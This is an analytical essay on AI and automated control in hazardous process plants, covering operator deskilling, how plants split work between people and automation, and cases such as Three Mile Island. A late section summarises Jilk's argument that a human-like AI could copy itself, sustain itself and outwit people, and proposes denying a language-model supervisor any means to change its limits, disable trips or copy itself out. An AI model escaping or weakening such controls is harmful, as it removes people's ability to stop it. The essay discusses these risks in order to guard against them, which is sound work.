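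Better displays can also replace old errors with new ones. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when nuclear control rooms moved from analogue instruments to digital screens, the share of incidents involving human error fell from 49 to 41 percent. But operators now made mistakes navigating the screens or misunderstood which mode a system was in.

Xiao and colleagues propose an AI agent that guides operators through procedures while a computer model of the operator estimates their workload. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, the agent can only suggest an action, which a person must approve. They tested the design on a nuclear plant simulator. Requiring approval is sensible if the operator has time to think, but the rule gives people the riskiest decisions and leaves the easier ones to the computer, which is the division of work Bainbridge warned about.

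### Where will the next veterans come from?

A more ambitious hope is that AI agents will let newer operators run plants as well as veterans do, which would help plant owners who are worried about retirements. No published trial appears to have tested this on a running plant, but Joo and Kim's results provide some indirect support. The language models they tested interpreted plant situations better when given a text with the lessons of past incidents. An agent could give newcomers the same lessons when they need them.

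Newcomers who have a veteran's information may still lack the veteran's ability. Bainbridge argues that people who follow advice react more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the steps themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in working out the steps. They may also learn less about the process if the display is so clear that they don't have to think.

Former manual operators ran the automated plants of 1983, and Bainbridge reports a concern that later generations would not have the skills those plants relied on. Yokkaichi may be in a similar position. The operators who judged the AI's recommendations during the six-month advisory phase had controlled the column by hand. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, an operator would make 32 in an eight-hour shift, or about 6,400 in a year of 200 shifts. Someone who joined after the AI became permanent in 2023 may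 have made very few.

The agent would then help most on ordinary days and be least dependable during an unfamiliar fault, when a new operator would have little experience to fall back on. A plant could give new operators some practice by asking them to choose an action before they see the AI's choice. This would take extra time, so it would suit quiet shifts better than emergencies.

### Fifteen Nordic operators

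Grid operators have similar worries. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 of them in the Nordic countries. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives detailed answers from what appears to be the same survey.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
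| More automated tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My present support tools improve my performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my present support tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The operators mostly want automation but distrust the tools they have been given. They complained of bugs, poor introductions to new systems, and developers who had not considered what users need. One said the alarm system gives many events the same priority, much as the one at Milford Haven did.

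Another asked, "Will we keep the manual fallback procedures fresh, or will we forget?" A third doubted that operators want the skills they would learn instead under automation, such as fixing bugs and understanding how the algorithms work.

Practice alone may not keep people able to take over. The Nordic electricity market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute periods, and one grid operator wrote that people could not repeat the current manual work every 15 minutes. If a round of balancing takes 20 minutes, even a perfectly trained person can do it once an hour but not four times. The grid companies would need a simpler emergency procedure or more staff.

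The survey is too small to support firm percentages. Even if the 15 operators were a random sample, which they were not, finding nine optimists among them would be consistent with anything from about 32 to 84 percent of all operators being optimistic. The response rate is unknown because some contacts at the grid companies did not reply and the companies keep their operator numbers confidential. The survey also recorded only opinions and did not test how well operators take over.

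Svensson interviewed 18 specialists from grids, hydropower and nuclear power, nine of whom had worked as operators. Many feared that automation would turn operators into passive observers who lose their skills. The agreement across industries makes the concern more credible, but the specialists were predicting skill loss, which the interviews didn't measure.

### Practice and time to take over

Airlines have faced this problem for longer. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes how Air France flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after a faulty airspeed reading led the automatic system to hand control to the crew. The official report listed lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. The airline association IATA now recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*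 reports that US aviation guidance tells pilots to keep checking whether the automation's outputs are reasonable. This advice is based on accidents and expert judgement, which is weaker evidence than a trial comparing crews who follow it with crews who don't.

Bainbridge suggests that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. If Yokkaichi lost its 40 percent steam saving during manual control, one hour of it in every eight would raise average steam use by about 8 percent. An hour a week would add much less, but nobody has established how much practice is enough. Operators would also have to choose calm periods for practice and leave the trips active.

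Simulators let people practise dangerous events safely. A simple one can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Still pictures of a control panel are not enough to teach them to recognise a fault by how readings change. A useful drill might reproduce the false level reading at Texas City, so that operators learn to compare the flows in and out.

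No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general strategies, and finds it ironic that companies train them to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that engineers try to suppress variation in how people work, even though few of their training programmes or procedures would succeed without it. Drills should therefore include problems that the written procedures do not fully cover.

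Operators also need to see how much further the controller can adjust. While a controller compensates for fouling by opening the coolant valve, the temperature display shows nothing unusual. But if the valve has opened from 60 to 90 percent over three months, a display of its remaining travel would show that only 10 percentage points are left, about a month at that rate. Since people stop watching displays that rarely change, the plant should add an alarm at 90 percent. That would give the operators weeks to arrange a cleaning, whereas a controller that hands over only when the valve is fully open might leave them minutes.

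Some failures develop much faster, and the right backup depends on the time available:

| Time before harm | Backup that can work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Automatic response | Reliable equipment that acts without the operator |
| Minutes | A rehearsed manual response | Frequent drills on a realistic simulator |
| Long enough to investigate | An operator who diagnoses the fault | Regular hands-on practice and a clear picture of the plant |

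If an operator needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand the state of the plant and another 10 to act, the controller has to hand over 25 to 40 minutes before the trip. Honeywell's average warning of 5 to 10 minutes would be too short for an operator who has not been following the unit, though it could help one who has. The cascade in the Iberian blackout took 22 seconds, so no handover could have worked. Bainbridge advises against building a process whose failures develop within a few seconds if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

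## Is it dangerous to build controllers without human-like cognition?

Plants keep operators as the backup for automation partly because people can think about faults nobody planned for. Some writers on process safety conclude that a controller without this ability should not run a hazardous process on its own. Whether they are right depends on what the ability consists of and whether something simpler can do the same job.

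### Five abilities

Human-like cognition here means the abilities people use to handle unfamiliar problems. The term is too vague to test directly, but it covers at least five abilities that engineers could test separately, for example in a plant simulator.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Predict what an action will do when the plant's records contain no example of it |
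| Transfer to new situations | Apply a lesson from one failed pump to a different kind of pump in another unit |
| Knowing when one does not know | Hand over, or report low confidence, when the readings fit no familiar fault |
| Understanding the purpose behind a rule | Depart from a procedure when following it would cause the harm it was meant to prevent, and follow it otherwise |
| Caring about the outcome | Give up production to protect people when neither the reward nor any rule requires it |

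Caring is the hardest to test, because a simulator shows only behaviour. A controller that cares about nothing will also give up production to protect people if it has a hard pressure limit. Caring would make a difference only where the designers forgot to set a limit.

Product names are a poor guide to a controller's cognitive abilities. Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2023), in *Ambiguous terminology for advanced control systems can impact the perception of risk*, surveyed chemical and process engineers about two overlapping terms. Of the 24 who finished the survey, 41 percent associated "advanced control" with increased safety awareness, but only 16 percent associated "automation and digitalisation" with it. The exact gap means little because it compares roughly ten people with four. The result is still a reason to test a product called Experion Cognition for particular abilities before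 assuming it has them.

David Jilk (2021) proposes a general test in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*. Evaluators show the system page-sized images containing questions that its designers have never seen and on which people average 75 to 90 percent. One sample question asks for two possible reasons why a garage door is open. The evaluators start with an estimate of how likely the system is to match human cognition, raise it moderately after each good score and cut it sharply after a bad one.

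Suppose the initial estimate of the probability that a system has human-level cognition is 15 percent, and that a system with such cognition passes 90 percent of the sets of questions while a narrower system passes half. One pass raises the estimate to 24 percent, and three passes raise it to 51 percent. Failing the first set would lower it to about 3 percent. For a plant, engineers could replace the images with undisclosed simulated faults and compare the system's results with those of trained operators. Jilk requires the same version of the system to take every test, because designers who could retrain it between tests might build in the answers.

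### Which tasks need thought?

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory divided human performance into three levels. At the skill level, people act without conscious attention, as when they ride a bicycle. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored rule taken from experience or written instructions. When no rule fits, they have to work at the knowledge level, where they make the goal explicit, use a mental model to predict the effects of different plans, and choose a plan.

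An operator can use the same reading differently at each level. Suppose a tank's gauge reads 4.8 metres and is rising. An operator who follows the needle while adjusting the inlet by hand is using the reading as what Rasmussen calls a signal. If 4.8 metres prompts the operator to close the inlet, the reading is a sign. If the operator compares it with the flows in and out and infers that a meter is wrong, it is a symbol. Operators can use a sign to select a rule, but not to write a new rule or predict how the process will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. People also find it hard to switch from one way of reading an instrument to another.

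Rasmussen was describing people, so applying the levels to machines is an analogy. Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, uses them in a framework for dividing work between people and autonomous systems. In a plant, the division might look like this:

| Level | Typical control task | What can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Hold a temperature at its setpoint; coordinate several valves | PID loop, MPC, learned controller |
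| Rule | Start the standby pump when the main one fails; trip at a pressure limit | Interlock, table of alarm responses, trained operator |
| Knowledge | Decide what to do when faults combine in a way that no procedure covers | Operator or engineer with time to think; possibly a language-model supervisor |

Almost everything a controller does in a year falls in the first two rows of the table. For example, the AI at Yokkaichi can adjust its valves without information about what butadiene is used for.

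Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, advise designers to support skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour without forcing people to a higher level than the task demands. The same advice makes sense for controllers. A safety trip that had to work out why the pressure was rising would act later than one that compared the pressure with a limit, and it could go wrong in more ways.

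### The case against controllers that don't understand

The argument that such controllers are dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious accidents arise in situations that the designers did not foresee.
2. Handling those situations takes abilities such as causal reasoning and understanding the purpose of a rule.
3. Learned controllers lack these abilities.
4. So it is unsafe to give learned controllers authority over hazardous processes.

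*Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, an essay in a newsletter about managing process safety, makes nearly the whole argument. It points out that safe operation needs both strict compliance with procedures and intelligent adaptation when reality departs from them. Experienced operators can sense danger from an odd sound or an unexpected trend before they can explain their concern. According to the essay, language models have no such experience and are weakest when conditions are new. It concludes that professionals should be very cautious about letting AI make decisions, which is milder than the fourth line above because it does not rule this out.

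Cummings, in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, supports the second and third premises as they apply to machine learning in general. Cummings argues that machine learning cannot use top-down reasoning, which applies general knowledge and context to a particular case, and that such reasoning is critical when uncertainty grows quickly and a system has to adapt to unknowns. Cummings wants clear certification criteria before companies release machine learning systems.

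### Did nobody foresee the accidents?

The accident record only partly supports the first premise. The tower at Texas City overfilled much as one had at Milford Haven eleven years earlier. Wen and colleagues attributed eight of the 30 US accidents they classified to mistakes in procedure or operation, and seven to late or missed maintenance and inspection. Foreseeing that equipment will fail without inspection does not require human-like cognition.

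One of their cases is a 2019 explosion at a plant that mixed chemicals in batches. An operator added potassium hydroxide to a tank containing an incompatible silicon-based polymer, and the mixture gave off hydrogen, which exploded and killed four employees. Drums of incompatible chemicals looked alike, and the building had no working gas detector. The operators noticed foam and fog, the kind of anomaly emphasized in the newsletter essay, and tried to ventilate the building and get out, but they ran out of time. A hydrogen detector connected to an alarm would have identified the gas, which doesn't require an understanding of chemistry.

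However, most accidents look foreseeable once investigators have explained them. Engineers can know about a hazard and still miss the sequence of events that leads to it. Spanish grid engineers knew that high voltage trips generators, but their security calculations that morning did not include a chain of such trips. A weaker premise, that no design team can list every path to an accident, is therefore safer and is enough for the rest of the argument.

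### Protection without understanding

Even if engineers can't list every path to an accident, they can often protect the point where many paths meet. Suppose 20 different faults can raise the pressure in a vessel, and the designers thought of only 12. Writing a procedure for each of the 12 would leave eight faults uncovered. A single relief valve doesn't need to identify the fault, so it covers all 20 as long as it is large enough for the fastest pressure rise among them.

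Wen and colleagues write that machines lack the situation awareness people have, but they still advise process plants to depend less on operators' procedures and more on simple equipment such as physical interlocks and automatic failsafes.

This kind of protection works only if a sensor measures the hazard and there is a safe state to go to. In the 2019 explosion, no sensor measured the hydrogen. An aircraft in flight has no safe state equivalent to closing the feed valve, and Wen gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Its MCAS software followed its fixed program and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to correct it, and two crashes killed 346 people.

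MCAS did not learn from data and had no understanding, so the case supports the second premise. But the pilots had human cognition and still could not save the aircraft. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and it acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high. These changes gave MCAS better information and less authority without giving it any understanding of flight.

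People working at the knowledge level also make mistakes. A teaching summary by Johnson, a computer scientist at Glasgow, lists workload and incomplete or incorrect knowledge among the typical causes. In the human error data that Wen uses, the chance of an error is 20 to 30 percent under mental fatigue and 6 to 35 percent under time pressure and stress.

Wen also calculates how much people contribute to the safety of a vessel that separates gas from liquid. A simple layers-of-protection analysis multiplies four failure probabilities: 0.01 for the control loop, 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm, 0.01 for the safety instrumented system and 0.01 for a manual shutdown.

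0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

The last factor is the standard failure probability for a trained person who is not under stress. But anyone who has to shut the unit down by hand after the other three layers have failed is surely under stress. If that probability is instead 0.35, the top of the range for time pressure, an accident is 35 times more likely.

Wen's more detailed model, which includes factors such as fatigue, noise and training, gives a probability between 0.000008 and 0.00011. An earlier analysis of the same separator left people out and gave a probability of about 0.0008 in a year. The two analyses used different failure data and defined failure differently, so the gap does not measure what people add, but it does suggest that a fallible person can be useful as an extra layer. Wen concludes that people are the most critical part of the system and also unreliable.

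### What do today's controllers lack?

According to Wen, people observe many kinds of things imprecisely, understand a situation as a whole, learn from failure, and get tired. AI measures a fixed set of things precisely and acts quickly, but follows programmed logic towards a permanent objective. Wen warns that it would be a disaster if AI dominated the control system, because AI makes no value judgement about human life.

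The comparison is less relevant to learned controllers than it seems. Wen counts ordinary control loops, alarms and safety instrumented systems as AI, focuses on them, and lists the lack of work on machine-learning controllers as a limitation. An automatic trip doesn't make a value judgement about human life either. A trip is allowed to override everyone because engineers made that judgement when they chose the limit.

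A policy like the one at Yokkaichi probably has none of the five abilities in a general form. It chooses valve moves that scored well in similar states. But engineers can supply narrow versions of some abilities separately. MPC contains a limited causal model, since it predicts what each adjustment will do. A controller that subtracts its model's uncertainty from its predictions, like the one in the simulated polymerisation reactor, makes a rough allowance for gaps in the model.

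Language models have more of these abilities, but unevenly. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, they diagnosed faults far better than a table of rules but intervened in most of the episodes that needed no action. A supervisor that can identify a fault but can't recognise when to leave the plant alone has only some of the abilities in the second premise. The models' success at diagnosis makes the newsletter essay's claim that they merely match patterns too sweeping as a prediction of what they can do in a control room, though its concern about false confidence is better founded.

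The third premise is thus roughly true of the learned controllers now running valves, and increasingly doubtful as a statement about AI in general.

### How much authority?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for every controller, because the danger also depends on how much the controller is allowed to do. A network that can correct a valve by at most 5 percentage points, and cannot change the safety trip, may be safe without any of the five abilities. Its safety depends on whether every correction in that range is safe, which engineers can investigate.

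AI controllers today usually have narrow authority. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes AI as working mostly within limits that conventional engineering has already set. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) criticizes this approach for adding new capabilities to a legacy foundation, and calls for control systems redesigned from first principles, with AI built in from the start.

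Both papers are mainly about manufacturing, where a machine tool can often stop between parts, but a reactor can't always pause like that. If a chemical plant adopted such a design and let the AI rearrange the control system, the people who approved the original boundaries would no longer know what their approval covered. The argument against controllers without understanding would then be much stronger, because the controller would be doing the work that engineers now do at the knowledge level.

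So the argument is a good reason not to give a learned controller broad authority without independent protection, but it doesn't rule out the arrangement at Yokkaichi, where the AI's authority is narrow and the column has separate protection.

### Working with people or replacing them

Arunthavanathan, Sajid and colleagues argue in *Process safety 4.0* (2024) that running a process plant without people raises safety concerns, so AI should work alongside operators and not replace them. They call this intelligence augmentation. AIChE's *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024), a summary of their article, gives three reasons not to rely on AI alone: it is opaque, it adapts poorly, and small disturbances can upset it.

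Texas A&M University's *Engineers Explore Intelligence Augmentation To Improve Safety* lists risks of augmentation, including human error in the feedback people give, biased judgement, and conflict between the person's decision and the AI's. Faisal Khan, one of the researchers, expects augmentation to reduce incidents and costs, but no plant trial compared the two approaches.

An operator and an AI could disagree often even if both have good judgment. Suppose each misjudges one upset in ten, independently of the other. Both will be wrong in only 1 percent of upsets, but one will be right and the other wrong in 18 percent. If the plant's rule is to go to a safe state whenever they disagree, those upsets will end in a shutdown or a reduced feed, and shutdowns have hazards of their own. If the operator always has the last word, mistakes will be as likely as they were without the AI, unless the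 operator can tell when the AI is right.

This also conflicts somewhat with the later accident study by Wen and two members of the team, Arunthavanathan and Sajid. Human intervention seldom stopped the accident in that study, so having a person present is not enough.

The choice between augmenting and replacing people is too coarse. At Yokkaichi, the controller replaced people in one task, but they stayed in charge of the column. It seems more useful to divide the work by Rasmussen's levels. Controllers would take over skill-level work where they do it better, independent equipment would handle the rules that must never fail, and people would spend their time on the cases that need thought. AI advice could help with those cases too, if operators get enough practice to judge it.

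### The opposite worry

Engineers who accepted the argument might try to build a controller with all five abilities. Jilk thinks a system with human-level, human-like cognition would be unlikely to stay under human control for long.

People keep final control of a machine as long as they can stop it from spreading and can reach its power switch. Human cognition running on a computer could be copied without loss, connected directly to machines and sped up. With these advantages over people, it could probably come to sustain itself without them and then outwit them. A system that lacks even one major human ability has a blind spot, which people will find and can use to stay in control.

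The newsletter essay treats the controller's lack of understanding as the danger, while Jilk treats it as the reason people can stay in control.

*Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (Jilk, 2017) developed part of the case earlier. It discusses an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep building more capable successors without human help. Jilk argues that to sustain one, a system would need something like the human ability to connect words with rich experience of the world. Otherwise it could not use the knowledge in human books or anticipate how people would try to stop it. People could deceive it, as the Allies deceived Germany by hiding that they had broken the Enigma code.

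Jilk states that he is not claiming an AI needs this ability to understand and operate in the world. A plant controller could therefore be very good at its job and still have the blind spots that keep it controllable. His worry is consistent with the practice of building narrow controllers.

Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, argues that people who study AI safety too readily assume that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Animals descend from ancestors that had to struggle to survive and reproduce, and AI systems do not. A system could therefore reason well about a reactor without wanting to preserve itself. Drexler was not replying to Jilk, whose claim covers only systems with human-like cognition, so both could be right. But Drexler's point suggests that engineers may be able to get the useful abilities without the rest of human-like cognition.

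Others think the human comparison is worth keeping. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on what is known about human and animal intelligence. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* points out that people already have many of the properties that researchers fear in AI, including deceptiveness and strong pursuit of goals. The same essay warns that an AI that behaves like a person may still lack a person's goodwill. A human-like controller might therefore not care about the outcome.

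Nobody has tested Jilk's conclusion, and one step in the argument looks weak for a process plant. A controller's blind spot helps people only if it gives them a way to stop the controller and they have time to use it. Failing to recognise a stuck level sensor doesn't make a controller easier to switch off, and the tank may overflow first. A more modest, practical lesson is that a language-model supervisor with broad abilities should have no means of changing its own limits, disabling the safety trip or copying itself out of the plant's network. Plants already restrict human operators with passwords and interlocks for much the same reason.

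General abilities also make a controller harder to verify. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, treats an agent as any program that chooses its next action from its whole history of inputs and outputs, and a standard of behaviour as a list of acceptable histories. He then uses Rice's theorem (1953) to show that no automatic procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always meet the standard.

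The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents. An agent that never acts is easy to verify, and a small network with fixed weights and a limited range of inputs, like the two-term valve controller described earlier, is also easy to verify in principle. For open-ended programs, where the theorem does limit verification, Jilk suggests a separate governor that works like a safety filter and need not change when the agent learns. But the governor checks actions, whereas people care about the consequences, which depend on a world that neither the agent nor the governor can predict completely.

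### A procedure that makes things worse

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. The valve was at the top of the pressuriser, a vessel that normally keeps the system under pressure by holding some steam above its water. As steam formed elsewhere in the system, water moved towards the open valve, and the level in the pressuriser rose. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely. They thought the high level meant the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency flow, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

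Rasmussen quotes the operators' testimony to Congress to show how hard it is to leave the rule level. Frederick explained that he had interpreted the gauge according to the emergency procedure, which its writers had based on the accidents they anticipated. Faust described how the crew searched several possible procedures for the one that covered what was happening, which he said "has not been written, in fact."

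*Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) describes procedures as a way of automating people, just as programs automate machines. Both work under the conditions their writers understood, but are rigid outside them and can quickly lead to instability. An operator who follows a written procedure in an unforeseen emergency has no advantage over a program that does the same.

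This case exposes a weakness in every position. The automatic protection correctly started the pumps when the pressure fell, and it needed no information about the valve to do so. The operators, who had human cognition, overruled the protection. A controller trained to imitate past operation would probably have cut the flow as well, since a high level had usually meant plenty of water. A language-model supervisor might have identified the problem, but it would also have been given the procedure, and a digital twin that didn't include the stuck valve could have approved the wrong action. An AI adviser assisting the crew would have had the same misleading level reading.

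Causal reasoning was the ability that mattered most. Two readings together were enough to reject the crew's explanation:

| Explanation | Level in the pressuriser | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Too much water | Rises | Rises, because the water squeezes the steam |
| Leak at the top of the pressuriser | Rises | Falls |

An operator who knew the limits of their own understanding would have left the pumps running until they could explain why the level was rising while the pressure was low. Keeping the purpose of the rule in mind would also have reminded them that controlling the pressuriser level was a means of protecting the reactor, and that the core needed water above all. Transferring knowledge from other situations mattered less, though experience of a similar leak at another plant would have helped. The operators did not lack concern for the outcome, since they had every reason to want the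 reactor safe.

These abilities do not have to be human-like. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the term "process model" for a controller's picture of how its process works, whether the controller is a person or an AI. A person's model comes from education and experience, and an AI's comes from training. Either model can be wrong about how the process will respond or how accurate the sensors are. The operators at Three Mile Island needed a more accurate process model, or a measurement that made their model's error obvious.

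One such measurement is simple to calculate:

margin = boiling temperature at the present pressure − water temperature

If the reactor's water is at 300°C, it is about 42°C below its boiling point at a pressure of 15 megapascals and 11°C below at 10. At 7 megapascals, 300°C is 14°C above the boiling point, so the water is boiling and may no longer be covering the core, whatever the level in the pressuriser. After the accident, US nuclear plants added displays of this margin. They also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that operators could restore cooling before they had identified the fault.

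Engineers had to reason about causes when they chose the margin as a symptom, but they could do it in an office with time to check their work. The calculation still depends on the pressure and temperature readings. If those were wrong too, the plant would again need someone who could work out what was happening without a procedure.
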